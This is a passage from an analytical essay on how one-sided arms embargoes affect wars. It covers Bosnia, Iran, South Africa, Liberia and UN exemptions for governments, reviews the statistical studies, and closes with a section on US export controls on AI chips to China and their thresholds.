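None of these routes could deliver enough tanks or heavy guns to break the siege. Andreas therefore argues that smuggling first prolonged the war, by allowing Sarajevo to hold out. Because the government depended on smugglers, weapons also went to the commanders with the best criminal contacts, which made it harder to build a regular army. In October 1993 the government had to fight some of the gangs that had defended the city the year before.

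The supply of arms improved after March 1994, when the United States persuaded the Bosnian government and the Croats to stop fighting and form a federation. In April the Croatian president, Franjo Tuđman, asked the US ambassador, Peter Galbraith, how Washington would view Iranian arms shipments to Bosnia through Croatia. Galbraith replied that he had "no instructions", which the Croatians took as approval. *The Secret Debate on Bosnia*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Clinton had decided not to object and that Iranian transport planes began to arrive in May.

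The CIA estimated that Iran sent about 14,000 tons of arms in all, worth $150 million to $200 million. That was about 70 times the weight of the weapons that smugglers flew to Liberia in the summer of 2002. Even so, the shipments were mostly light weapons, because Croatia still controlled what passed through.

In November 1994 the United States, under pressure from Congress, stopped helping to enforce the embargo in the Adriatic. The Los Angeles Times' *End of U.S. Arms Embargo Adds to Bosnia Conflict* reported that the conflict escalated dramatically within three days, as the Serbs retook nearly all the ground they had lost around Bihać. France and Spain warned that they might withdraw their peacekeepers if more arms got through.

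The government had launched its offensive at Bihać weeks before the American decision, and the Serbs had good reason to counter-attack in any case, so the timing supports the intelligence forecasts less than it seems to. The decision can have made little immediate difference to the supply of arms, since the Iranian shipments came by air. It mattered more as a sign of which side the United States supported.

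### The forecasts and the events of 1995

By spring 1995 the Serbs believed time was against them. The DCI Interagency Balkan Task Force's *Bosnian Military Situation After the Withdrawal of UN Peacekeepers* (1995), dated 1 June, reports that their commander, Ratko Mladić, was calling for an offensive to win the war. Arms leaking through the embargo and better training were slowly giving the Serbs the motive for preventive attack that opponents of lifting the embargo had feared.

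Many of the dangers that opponents of lifting the embargo had predicted happened while it was still in force. In late May 1995, the Serbs took more than 300 peacekeepers hostage after NATO air strikes. In July they overran Srebrenica and Žepa, eastern towns that the UN had declared safe areas, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. These events weaken the claim that the embargo protected the peacekeepers and the eastern towns, though it may have delayed the attacks. Opponents of lifting it could still argue that announcing an end to the embargo in 1993 or 1994 would have brought the same disaster sooner and to more places.

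Congress voted that summer to end American participation in the embargo altogether, and Clinton vetoed the bill in August. By then the war had turned against the Serbs. On 4 August the Croatian army attacked the Krajina, the main Serb-held region of Croatia, and overran it within days. Most of its Serb population fled, and Serbia did not intervene. On 30 August, two days after a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market, NATO began bombing the Bosnian Serbs, and it continued until mid-September with one pause. Croatian and Bosnian government forces advanced through western Bosnia at the same time, reducing the territory the Serbs held from about 70 percent of the country to about half. A ceasefire took effect on 12 October.

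In its June report, the task force judged that, without substantial outside intervention, neither side could decisively defeat the other for several years. It expected Serbia to supply the Bosnian Serbs with enough to avoid a major defeat. The fighting ended less than five months later. The analysts had correctly identified the conditions for a change in the balance, most clearly in November 1994, but thought them unlikely to occur soon.

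They were right about the heavy weapons. The government never received the hundreds of tanks and guns they thought it needed for a large offensive of its own, and it advanced furthest where the Croatian army provided such weapons. Their central forecast, that lifting the embargo would not bring an early peace, was never tested because the Council kept the embargo until the war ended.

### What brought the Serbs to a settlement

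Andreas considers the smuggled weapons an essential condition for the settlement, along with American diplomacy, NATO's air strikes and the strained relations between Serbia and the Bosnian Serbs. Some of his evidence comes from interviews with former Bosnian commanders, who had reason to emphasise their own army's role. Still, the weapons plainly helped the government survive. They also allowed it to tie down Serb troops along a very long front, which left the Serbs few reserves to send west when the Croatians attacked.

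The Croatian army probably did the most to change who held territory. It had tanks and artillery. Its victory in the Krajina came more than three weeks before NATO's bombing campaign, so the bombing cannot explain it. Croatia had been under the same embargo since 1991, but it had captured weapons from Yugoslav army barracks early on and could bring in more along its coast. In four years it built a force that could defeat the Serbs.

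NATO's bombing damaged the Bosnian Serbs' communications and ammunition depots and persuaded them to pull their heavy weapons back from around Sarajevo. It also made a Bosnian Serb recovery look unlikely. Its effect on the fighting in the west is hard to separate from that of the ground offensive, which took place at the same time.

Serbia's choices explain why military defeat turned so quickly into an agreement. Milošević wanted the economic sanctions lifted, and at the end of August the Bosnian Serb leaders agreed to let him lead the negotiations for them. If he had sent the Yugoslav army instead, the Croatian and Bosnian advance might have stalled.

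The settlement reached at Dayton, Ohio, in November gave the Serbs 49 percent of Bosnia, a share they had refused in 1994, when they held far more. This supports Khalilzad's view that they would not compromise until the military balance changed. It gives less support to the idea that lifting the embargo alone would have changed that balance, because the government also needed an ally with heavy weapons and needed Serbia to stay out.

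### From the embargo to agreed ratios

The day after the parties agreed terms at Dayton, the Security Council decided to phase out the embargo. It would allow most arms after 90 days and heavy weapons after 180, and the last restrictions ended in June 1996. According to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the parties also agreed to import no arms for 90 days, and no heavy weapons for 180 days or until they had an arms control agreement.

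The purpose, according to OHR's *Annex 1B*, the treaty text published by the office that oversees the peace, was a stable military balance at the lowest level of arms. The treaty also contained a default in case the negotiators failed. OHR's *Agreement on Regional Stabilization* gives the limits as percentages of a baseline, which was Yugoslavia's own holdings:

| Party | Limit, as a percentage of the baseline |
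|---|---|
| Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) | 75 |
| Croatia | 30 |
| Bosnia: the Federation of Bosniaks and Croats | 20 |
| Bosnia: Republika Srpska, the Serb entity | 10 |

Yugoslavia, Croatia and Bosnia as a whole therefore had limits in the ratio 5:2:2, which the Arms Control Association says was based on their populations. Within Bosnia, the Federation could have twice as many heavy weapons as the Serbs, who in 1993 had about four times as many tanks as the government.

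The limits looked less favourable to the Federation if its neighbours joined a war. Yugoslavia and Republika Srpska together could have 85 units for every 20 in the Federation, or more than four to one. If Croatia fought on the Federation's side, the ratio would fall to 1.7 to one. The Federation's security still depended on Croatia's friendship and Serbia's restraint, or on outside troops.

The parties signed the final agreement in Florence on 14 June 1996 (United Nations, 1996). It used the same ratios and covered tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. By the end of October 1997 the parties had destroyed more than 6,500 weapons. The default had made it harder to gain by delaying, because a party that blocked an agreement would have faced much the same limits.

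The United States also promised to train and equip the Federation's army, partly so that the Bosnian government would feel safe enough to sign. The limits left the Federation room to acquire heavy weapons, while Republika Srpska had to give many up. The private American company MPRI provided the training. The United States donated surplus equipment, including tanks, and several Muslim countries contributed money.

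The United States also used the programme to put pressure on Bosnia. It insisted that Bosnia send its Iranian military advisers home, and in June 1996 Clinton certified that the Iranian units had left. The first large delivery still had to wait until November, when the Bosnian government removed Hasan Čengić, a deputy defence minister who had negotiated many of its secret arms deals.

Several European governments disliked the programme because they feared that a stronger Federation would try to retake Serb territory. It did not, but the presence of some 60,000 NATO troops in the first year would have made any attack extremely risky, which also makes it difficult to credit the peace to the weapons ratios. Konstanty and Schreiber (2006), writing in the magazine of the European security organisation that oversaw the agreement, credited the agreement with a wide-ranging and continuing effect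 on peace and stability. By then Bosnia had begun to merge its two armies, so the ratio between them mattered less and less.

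## How wars under one-sided embargoes ended

In Bosnia the embargo weakened the government most, but the Serbs were losing ground when the war ended. Other wars ended with the restricted side giving way. In 1988 Iran accepted a ceasefire it had resisted for a year, and South Africa agreed to leave Namibia. In 2003 Liberia's president went into exile. All three governments were short of weapons, but they also faced debts, defeats or foreign troops that might have made them give way even without an embargo.

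### Iran, 1983 to 1988

When Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran's forces had mostly American weapons, because the United States had armed the Shah until the revolution of 1979. By the summer of 1982 Iran had driven the Iraqis from most of its territory. It then carried the war into Iraq and demanded the removal of Saddam Hussein. In 1983 the United States began Operation Staunch, a legally non-binding diplomatic campaign to persuade other governments to stop selling arms to Iran. Iraq went on buying aircraft, tanks and missiles from the Soviet Union and France, using loans from the Arab Gulf states.

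Iran always found arms suppliers, and China and North Korea became the main ones. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration itself secretly sold Iran about 2,000 anti-tank missiles, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. These deals kept Iran's infantry fighting but could not keep its large American-built air force flying. Western estimates from 1987 put Iraq's forces at about 500 combat aircraft and 4,500 tanks, and Iran's at about 60 serviceable aircraft and 1,000 tanks.

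In April 1988 Iraq took about a day and a half to retake the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years. More Iraqi victories followed, and on 18 July Iran accepted Security Council Resolution 598, which called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal to the border. Ayatollah Khomeini explained the decision in a letter to senior officials, which the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani published in 2006. According to the letter, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards saw no prospect of victory for five years. To attack after that, he wanted 350 infantry brigades, 2,500 tanks, 3,000 artillery pieces and 300 combat aircraft.

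The letter is unusually direct evidence that a shortage of heavy weapons influenced a decision to stop fighting. But the commander also wanted hundreds of brigades, and Iran was no longer finding the volunteers it needed, a shortage that foreign arms sales could not have fixed. Iraq had also used nerve gas and fired nearly 200 missiles at Tehran and other cities that spring. Iran's oil income had collapsed with the price of oil in 1986. The US Navy sank Iranian ships in April and shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July, killing 290 people, and some Iranian leaders feared that the United States was about to enter the war.

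Operation Staunch probably widened a gap in arms supplies between Iraq and Iran that Iraq's credit and foreign backers would have opened anyway. It took five years to contribute to ending the war on terms that Iran could probably have had in 1982, and it helped Iraq's government, which had started the war.

Iran could not replace its aircraft under the restrictions, so it turned to missiles and drones. It obtained its first ballistic missiles from Libya in 1985, bought more from North Korea and then learned to build them. It also flew simple reconnaissance drones over Iraqi lines during the war, and by 2022 it was supplying attack drones to Russia for use in Ukraine. The campaign of the 1980s was only one cause of this shift, because later American and UN restrictions also kept Iran from renewing its air force. Missiles did not fully replace the missing aircraft. In June 2025 Iran fired hundreds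 of missiles at Israel but could not stop Israeli aircraft from bombing Tehran.

### South Africa and the war in Angola

Resolution 418 of November 1977 imposed the first mandatory UN arms embargo on a member state, and it applied only to South Africa. South Africa occupied Namibia at the time, and its army fought from there in southern Angola to support UNITA. The Angolan government had Soviet weapons and Cuban troops and was under no embargo.

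South Africa had started preparing well before 1977, because the Security Council had called for a voluntary embargo in 1963. The state company Armscor produced armoured vehicles, ammunition and a long-range howitzer, the G5, which could outrange the Soviet guns in Angola. The G5 drew on the work of Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer who went to prison in the United States for his company's illegal exports to South Africa. Israel helped South Africa modernise its French Mirage fighters, but South Africa could not build or buy a new fighter.

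Soviet deliveries to Angola in the 1980s included MiG-23 fighters, radars and anti-aircraft missiles. During the fighting around the town of Cuito Cuanavale in 1987 and 1988, South African pilots could no longer count on controlling the air. They flew ageing aircraft from distant bases, and South Africa could not replace any it lost. In early 1988 Cuban forces moved towards the Namibian border and built airfields within reach of it. On 27 June MiG-23s bombed South African positions at the Calueque dam, killing about a dozen soldiers.

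In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement in New York under which South Africa would let Namibia become independent and Cuba would withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola. The embargo had made the air war harder for South Africa to win, and its leaders had to consider the losses they would suffer in a larger battle with the Cubans. Their other reasons to settle included foreign banks' refusal to renew loans since 1985, unrest at home and white voters' dislike of losing conscripts. The Soviet Union under Gorbachev also wanted to end an expensive commitment, which made its allies more willing to compromise.

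South Africa also got the Cuban departure it had wanted for years, so the agreement was closer to an exchange than a surrender. The case for the embargo's influence is strongest on timing and aircraft, and weaker on its main purpose, ending apartheid. Apartheid ended after 17 years of the ban, and South Africa had also faced trade and financial sanctions. The Council lifted the embargo in May 1994, after the country's first democratic election.

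### Liberia, 2001 to 2003

The Security Council imposed the embargo of March 2001 to punish Liberia's government. President Charles Taylor was then fighting a rebel group called Liberians United for Reconciliation and Democracy (LURD), but the ban covered the whole country. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament, the Council reaffirmed in November 2002 that the ban applied to any recipient in Liberia, including non-state groups.

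If the embargo became one-sided in effect, it was because a neighbouring government backed LURD. In *Liberia Guinea Flouts Arms Embargo* (2003), Human Rights Watch accused Guinea of supporting the rebels while sitting on the Security Council. In July 2003 LURD indiscriminately shelled the capital, Monrovia, and killed scores of people. Human Rights Watch's *Weapons Sanctions, Military Supplies, and Human Suffering* identifies Guinea as the supplier of the mortar rounds and criticises the United States for assisting Guinea. But it also says that all three of Liberia's warring factions obtained weapons easily, as Taylor's government had with its smuggling flights in 2002.

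Taylor resigned and left for Nigeria on 11 August, and the parties signed a peace agreement a week later. Escribà-Folch (2010), in *Economic sanctions and the duration of civil conflicts*, reports the argument that the embargo helped stabilise the conflict by making arms deliveries harder and less predictable. Taylor complained that it had tied his hands, but a losing president has good reason to blame an embargo. Escribà-Folch also mentions the diamond sanctions of 2001, which reduced the government's income.

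The rebels' advance on the capital probably mattered more than either. In June, a UN-backed court had also made public its indictment of Taylor for war crimes. Nigerian peacekeepers were arriving, American warships lay offshore and President George W. Bush was calling on Taylor to leave. If Guinea's help to the rebels was decisive, the embargo contributed mainly by slowing Taylor's resupply while others broke it to supply his enemies.

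After Taylor left, the embargo gradually came to favour the government. SIPRI records that the Council lifted it for the Liberian government in December 2009, at first for a trial year and with advance notice of deliveries. The Council ended the remaining restrictions in May 2016.

### Embargoes written to favour a government

The Council has most often changed its embargoes in civil wars by exempting the forces of a government it recognises while continuing to restrict the armed groups. It first imposes a ban on a country or region, then grants the exemption after such a government takes office or asks for help.

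| Country | First UN embargo | Exemption of the government | Ban on armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | October 1997, whole country | June 1998 | Ended September 2010 |
| Somalia | January 1992, whole country | In stages from 2007, complete in December 2023 | Continued against al-Shabaab after 2023 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | July 2003, armed groups in the east; whole country from April 2005 | In stages, complete at the end of 2022 | Renewed June 2025 |
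| Central African Republic | December 2013, whole country | In stages, complete by July 2024 | Renewed July 2025 |

In Sierra Leone the Council first acted against a military junta that had overthrown the elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah. *United Nations Arms Embargoes*, a study by Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman for SIPRI and Uppsala University, describes how the West African bloc ECOWAS combined talks, sanctions and force. The junta agreed to a timetable for restoring Kabbah only after the embargo came into effect, but it did not step down. Nigerian-led troops removed it in February 1998. In June the Council exempted the government from the embargo but kept it on the rebels, who consisted of the remains of the junta and the Revolutionary United Front (RUF).

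The rebels invaded the capital seven months later. UN investigators found that they were receiving arms through Liberia and Burkina Faso. One shipment of 68 tons reached Burkina Faso in March 1999. A peace agreement signed that July collapsed the following year, when the RUF took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage. The war ended in January 2002, after British troops had intervened, Guinea had attacked the RUF from across the border and the UN force had grown to about 17,000.

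The Council's 2001 sanctions on Liberia probably did more to make the embargo effective than the original resolution did. They were the first the Council had imposed on a state for breaking an arms embargo on a neighbour. The RUF was already in retreat by then, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing its supplier from the effect of the attacks on it. Still, the sequence suggests that restricting a rebel group may require restricting the government that supplies it.

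In Somalia, an embargo on the whole country had very little effect for 15 years. According to Cortright and colleagues, the sanctions committee rarely met and did nothing to encourage compliance. In 2007, the UN Security Council allowed weapons for African Union peacekeepers and for building up Somali security forces. In 2013, it lifted much of the embargo on the government, with strong American support and despite doubts among European members. In return, the government had to report on how it registered, stored and distributed its weapons.

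The Somali government had argued that the embargo was hindering its fight against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. But al-Shabaab still controlled about a fifth of the country years after the UN Security Council partially lifted the embargo. In 2017 the group began making its own explosives instead of relying on material from old munitions, a substitution that a ban on finished weapons could not prevent. The Council therefore restricted components for improvised bombs in 2019, which it had not done in any other conflict. It lifted the remaining restrictions on the government in December 2023. In early 2025 al-Shabaab retook several towns that the government had captured in an offensive two years earlier.

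An embargo that favours a government can do little for it when a neighbour with a capable army backs the rebels, as happened in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By the end of 2022 the government could import any weapon without informing the UN, while the ban on armed groups in the east remained in force. In January 2025 one of those groups, M23, captured Goma, the largest city in the region. UN experts had reported that thousands of Rwandan soldiers were fighting alongside M23.

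In January 2021, an alliance of armed groups surrounded Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. Russian and Rwandan troops did the most to drive them back. These troops helped the government more than its partial right to import weapons, which it had held since the embargo began.

### How exempted weapons reach the rebels

Vorrath, who studied the Somali, Congolese, Central African and Libyan embargoes, found that in almost every conflict there was a high risk of weapons leaving official stocks. Soldiers sell them, commanders pass them to allied militias, and rebels steal them or capture them in battle. More than 20,000 weapons and 13 million rounds of ammunition reached the Somali government between 2013 and September 2016. UN experts found a significant gap between the number of weapons it received and the number it distributed to the army.

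Leakage defeats the purpose of an exemption when the rebels obtain a larger share of the government's new weapons than they held of the existing stock. Suppose that a government has 20,000 rifles and the rebels have 5,000, a fifth of the total. The government imports another 10,000, but 30 percent of them end up with the rebels. The government then has 27,000 and the rebels 8,000, so its lead falls from four to one to about 3.4 to one. Any leakage above a fifth would have reduced its lead. The stronger the government is at the start, the less leakage it takes to do this.

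Nobody knows the true share in Somalia or the other countries, because the governments' records are too poor. The risk is also much smaller for aircraft and heavy artillery, which rebels can seldom operate. The calculation therefore supports Vorrath's case for controls on storage and registration more than the case for keeping governments under embargo. In the Central African Republic, most of the armed groups' equipment in the first years of the ban apparently came from state arsenals, and the committee wrote to ask the government to manage its stocks better.

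Governments have often ignored the conditions attached to their exemptions. UN experts reported that Congo received more than 2,000 tons of military material irregularly between January 2018 and 2020. Until at least 2019, official documents listed payments for military equipment and training as purchases of agricultural goods. China's armed forces and Chinese companies delivered equipment to Congo eight times without notifying the committee.

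### Losing leverage over the government

The Council can offer to ease an embargo on a government in return for reforms. It cannot make a similar offer to a rebel group, because a peace process normally aims to disarm the group. When the Council exempts the government, it therefore gives up most of its bargaining power over the only party it could have influenced this way.

The Security Council could restore the restrictions if the government broke its promises, but Vorrath found that it did so only once in ten years across her four cases, in Libya in 2014. Tightening a ban shows that the Council no longer trusts the government, and may cast doubt on a peace process that Council members are sponsoring. Governments understand this, and they can also find other patrons. While France, Britain and the United States made their support for the Central African government conditional on reform of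 its security forces, Russia sent instructors and fighters from the Wagner mercenary group and argued for lifting the embargo.

Council members can also protect themselves or their friends inside the committee. Rwanda sat on the Council in 2013 and 2014, when UN experts were documenting its links to M23. Under the consensus rule, the committee's work on Congo almost stopped.

Lifting the last restrictions in Congo and Somalia did not give their governments a clear military advantage, so the Council gained rather little by giving up this leverage. There is still a reasonable case for giving it up, because a government that has to ask permission to buy ammunition while rebels smuggle it freely will resent the rule and may lose territory in the meantime. UN experts in the Central African Republic replied that the exemptions already allowed the government to equip its forces, and they suspected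 that the embargo also served as a pretext for blaming the UN. Both arguments can be true of the same embargo if approvals are available but slow.

### What the statistical studies found

Case studies cannot show how often embargoes help, because historians choose memorable cases. Fruchart and colleagues instead examined all 27 mandatory UN embargoes imposed between 1990 and 2006, following each target year by year with indicators that depended on the embargo's aim. For embargoes meant to settle a war, they recorded whether the parties carried out peace agreements and how much the parties fought. For those meant to strengthen a legitimate government, they used political statements and violence against civilians.

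Embargoes coincided with better behaviour by the target in only a quarter of the yearly observations. Results were better where the target had difficulty using its neighbours' borders, and UN peacekeepers also seemed to help in many of the 17 cases where they were present. Changes of leader may explain some of the successes. In seven of the 12 cases in which a leader fell suddenly or by force, Fruchart and colleagues found a strong link between the change and better behaviour. Liberia, for example, improved after Taylor had gone.

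A study comparing blanket and partial embargoes looked at Iraq, Rwanda and Sierra Leone, where the UN Security Council replaced a ban on the whole country with one on non-governmental forces. The governments could then equip themselves to fight, but the study observed no improvement in the targets' behaviour. Three cases are too few for a general rule, and a group that is losing a war may fight harder before it gives in.

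Escribà-Folch asked how sanctions affect the length and outcome of civil wars. His data cover 87 wars in 63 countries between 1959 and 1999. Of the 66 that finished, 49 ended in a military victory and 17 in a negotiated settlement. He compared years with and without sanctions using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event. The analysis accounted for income, population, ethnic divisions, natural resources and other factors.

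Using only data from 1971 onwards, Escribà-Folch found that sanctions in general were associated with shorter wars, and that a total economic embargo had by far the largest effect. Multilateral arms embargoes had no significant effect on a war's length, but they made a military victory less likely. The estimate implies that the odds of a war ending in victory in a given year, rather than continuing, were about 77 percent lower under an arms embargo. Negotiated settlements appeared more likely, but the result narrowly missed even the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance. Escribà-Folch warns that these results are sensitive to the size of the sample.

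He suggests this may be because embargoes balance the two sides' power. That is possible where the stronger side depends on imports, but the Bosnian embargo did the opposite. Another explanation is that an embargo leaves both armies too short of heavy weapons to win. His data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they do not include which side the embargo hurt more or which side won.

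Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce analysed 213 civil wars between 1816 and 1997. They found, according to Escribà-Folch, that outside military support for one side brought that side victory sooner but made a negotiated settlement less likely. An enforced one-sided embargo could work in the same way, since it also improves one side's chances. Its effect should usually be smaller and slower, however, because it only withholds weapons from the enemy, while support delivers soldiers and weapons directly.

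In a 2017 article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Lisa Hultman and Dursun Peksen analyzed data on sanctions and battle deaths in Africa's internal conflicts from 1989 to 2005. Arms embargoes in force were associated with fewer battle deaths, while threatened embargoes and economic sanctions were associated with more. One plausible reason for the link with threats is that they give the parties time to stockpile weapons and a reason to fight before supplies stop, as the bargaining model predicts for an embargo that only one side fears.

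Fewer battle deaths don't necessarily mean less suffering. In *Embargoes, Weapons, and Violence*, Amira Jadoon and Bryan Early found that embargoed governments turned to repression. Battle deaths can fall while repression rises because a government that lacks the weapons to attack a rebel army may still have enough rifles to attack villages it suspects of helping the rebels.

The most recent study, *UN Peacekeeping Stance and Civil Conflict Duration* (Pan, 2026), concerns partisanship more broadly and examines 210 civil conflicts from 1946 to 2015. It is a master's thesis, defended at Duke University in March 2026, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed journal article. Pan counted how often Security Council resolutions supported or condemned each side. The Council took a position on 52 of the conflicts, leaning towards the government in 33, the rebels in six and neither in 13.

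Pan then estimated how these positions related to the chance that a conflict would end in the following year. Conflicts tended to last longer when the Council leaned towards either side, but this result became only marginally significant after Pan allowed for other differences between the conflicts, and sanctions did not clearly change it. When Pan separated praise from condemnation, statements supporting the government were associated with longer wars and statements supporting rebels with shorter ones. The finding on support for rebels in particular rests on very few cases. Resolutions are also a poor measure of arms supplies, since the Council can condemn a rebel group for years while the group keeps receiving weapons.

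### Why the studies say little about one-sidedness

Most of these studies record an embargo as either present or absent. The ban on all of Yugoslavia then counts the same as the ban on UNITA alone, although the first restricted a government under attack and the second a rebel group. If embargoes help the side they don't restrict to win, a study that combines embargoes on governments with embargoes on rebels may find no effect. Jadoon and Early avoid part of this problem by looking at embargoed governments and the arms they still received, but they explain violence against civilians, not who won.

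To measure one-sidedness directly, a researcher would need to know what arms each side had at the start and what it received each year. Estimates for Bosnia vary widely even though several intelligence services were watching, and no such estimates exist for most rebel groups. The text of an embargo is much easier to record, but relying on it would mean classifying Congo's embargo as favouring the government even in the year rebels captured Goma.

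The choice of wars also distorts the results, because the Council tends to act on those that are already long, bloody and hard to end. Suppose that in any year a hard war has a 10 percent chance of ending and an easy war a 30 percent chance, and that an embargo raises each chance by half, to 15 and 45 percent. If nine in ten embargoed wars are hard, 18 percent of embargoed wars end each year. If only four in ten of the other wars are hard, 22 percent of those other wars end each year. Embargoes would then appear to prolong wars, although in this example they make every war more likely to end in a given year.

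Researchers try to correct for this by comparing wars with similar death tolls, incomes and armies. This corrects only for differences they can measure, and they can rarely measure how determined leaders are or how much help a neighbour will give. Successful threats cause a related problem, because a party that gives in to a threat is not embargoed and so is left out of the comparison. Fruchart and colleagues found two such cases among 21 threats, so researchers probably miss few successes this way.

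Selection can also make embargoes look more effective than they are. The Council imposed its first embargo on Congo seven months after most of the parties had agreed to share power, when the fighting might have declined anyway. It also tends to keep an embargo until the target's behaviour improves, so studies of the months around an embargo's end will find improvement whether or not the embargo caused it. The longest-running embargoes, almost by definition, are on wars that nobody has managed to end.

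## How the US embargo on AI chips for China works and leaks

The US embargo on AI chips is a set of export rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly rewritten since 2022. The rules restrict exports to China and a list of other countries, but they don't limit how many chips American developers can buy. Researchers who study arms embargoes seldom know how many weapons each side received. The record on AI chips is better in places, because a committee of Congress has published licence data and Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, reports its sales every quarter.

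### What the rules cover

The rules cover advanced chips, the equipment for making them, the contract manufacture of chips that Chinese companies design and, since November 2026, some remote use of chips in other countries.

BIS grades chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area also need one, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them.

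A government can restrict AI chips more easily than rifles because few companies can make the chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it has never delivered one to China. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. TSMC can hardly ignore the rule because its factories depend on American equipment.

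Controls on chipmaking equipment are looser than controls on chips. ASML still sells older machines to China and expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Chinese factories use such machines to make AI chips, though less efficiently and in smaller numbers than TSMC.

The rules define the restricted side partly by Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names all 24 countries on the list as of November 2026. China is on it because the United States has refused to sell it weapons since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, so the chip embargo is partly an extension of an older arms embargo. The list also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Somalia, the Central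 African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose governments the UN has exempted from its own arms embargoes.

Since 17 November 2023, the rules have depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are sent. A supplier needs a licence to sell an advanced chip to any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to its subsidiaries, wherever they operate. Later changes made exporters unsure whether this still applied, so BIS confirmed it on 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

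### From the first rule to the H200 licences

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, combined tests of a chip's processing power and of how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's processing power but slower connections, so Nvidia could legally sell it to China. A year later, the second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the connection test and added the density test. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The former supplier designed the substitutes for China, whereas the restricted side in the arms cases had to find its own.

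In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Investigators had found parts made by TSMC inside AI processors from Huawei, a Chinese company under separate US sanctions. In January 2025 BIS therefore told contract manufacturers to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise.

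The same month, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to replace it. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that this gap allowed data centres to multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power from them.

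Policy on direct sales changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. In December President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip with the H100's processing power and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau now reviews applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

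The conditions limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity sold for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff when they arrived there from Taiwan.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
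|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,824 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Never allowed |

Within nine months, the US government went from blocking the H20 to licensing the H200, which has more than six times its total processing performance (TPP). The government could defend this by arguing that the best American chips had improved in the meantime. Raising the limit as chips improve preserves a gap between the two sides, but the restricted side's computing power still grows.

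### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement and a possible sign of disagreement inside the government. The timing was also political, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China. Huang returned after 11 days.

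The rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. At 15,824 TPP per chip, that is 758 H100s. TechCrunch estimates about 750, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats that figure. With the newer B200, the limit is 333 chips. This is low by the standards of AI training. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP.

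Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 5,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The supplier has to ask about the data centre's customers. The Chinese company would get 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. If the data centre refuses to describe its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

If the data centre plans to rent out 600 chips, the total is 9.5 million TPP and the supplier can ship without a licence. If it raises the number to 800 a year later, the total becomes 12.7 million. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Splitting the 800 chips between two sites that share workloads does not avoid the licence requirement, because BIS adds linked data centres together. Renting through a Singapore company that trains models for the Chinese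 company does not avoid it either.

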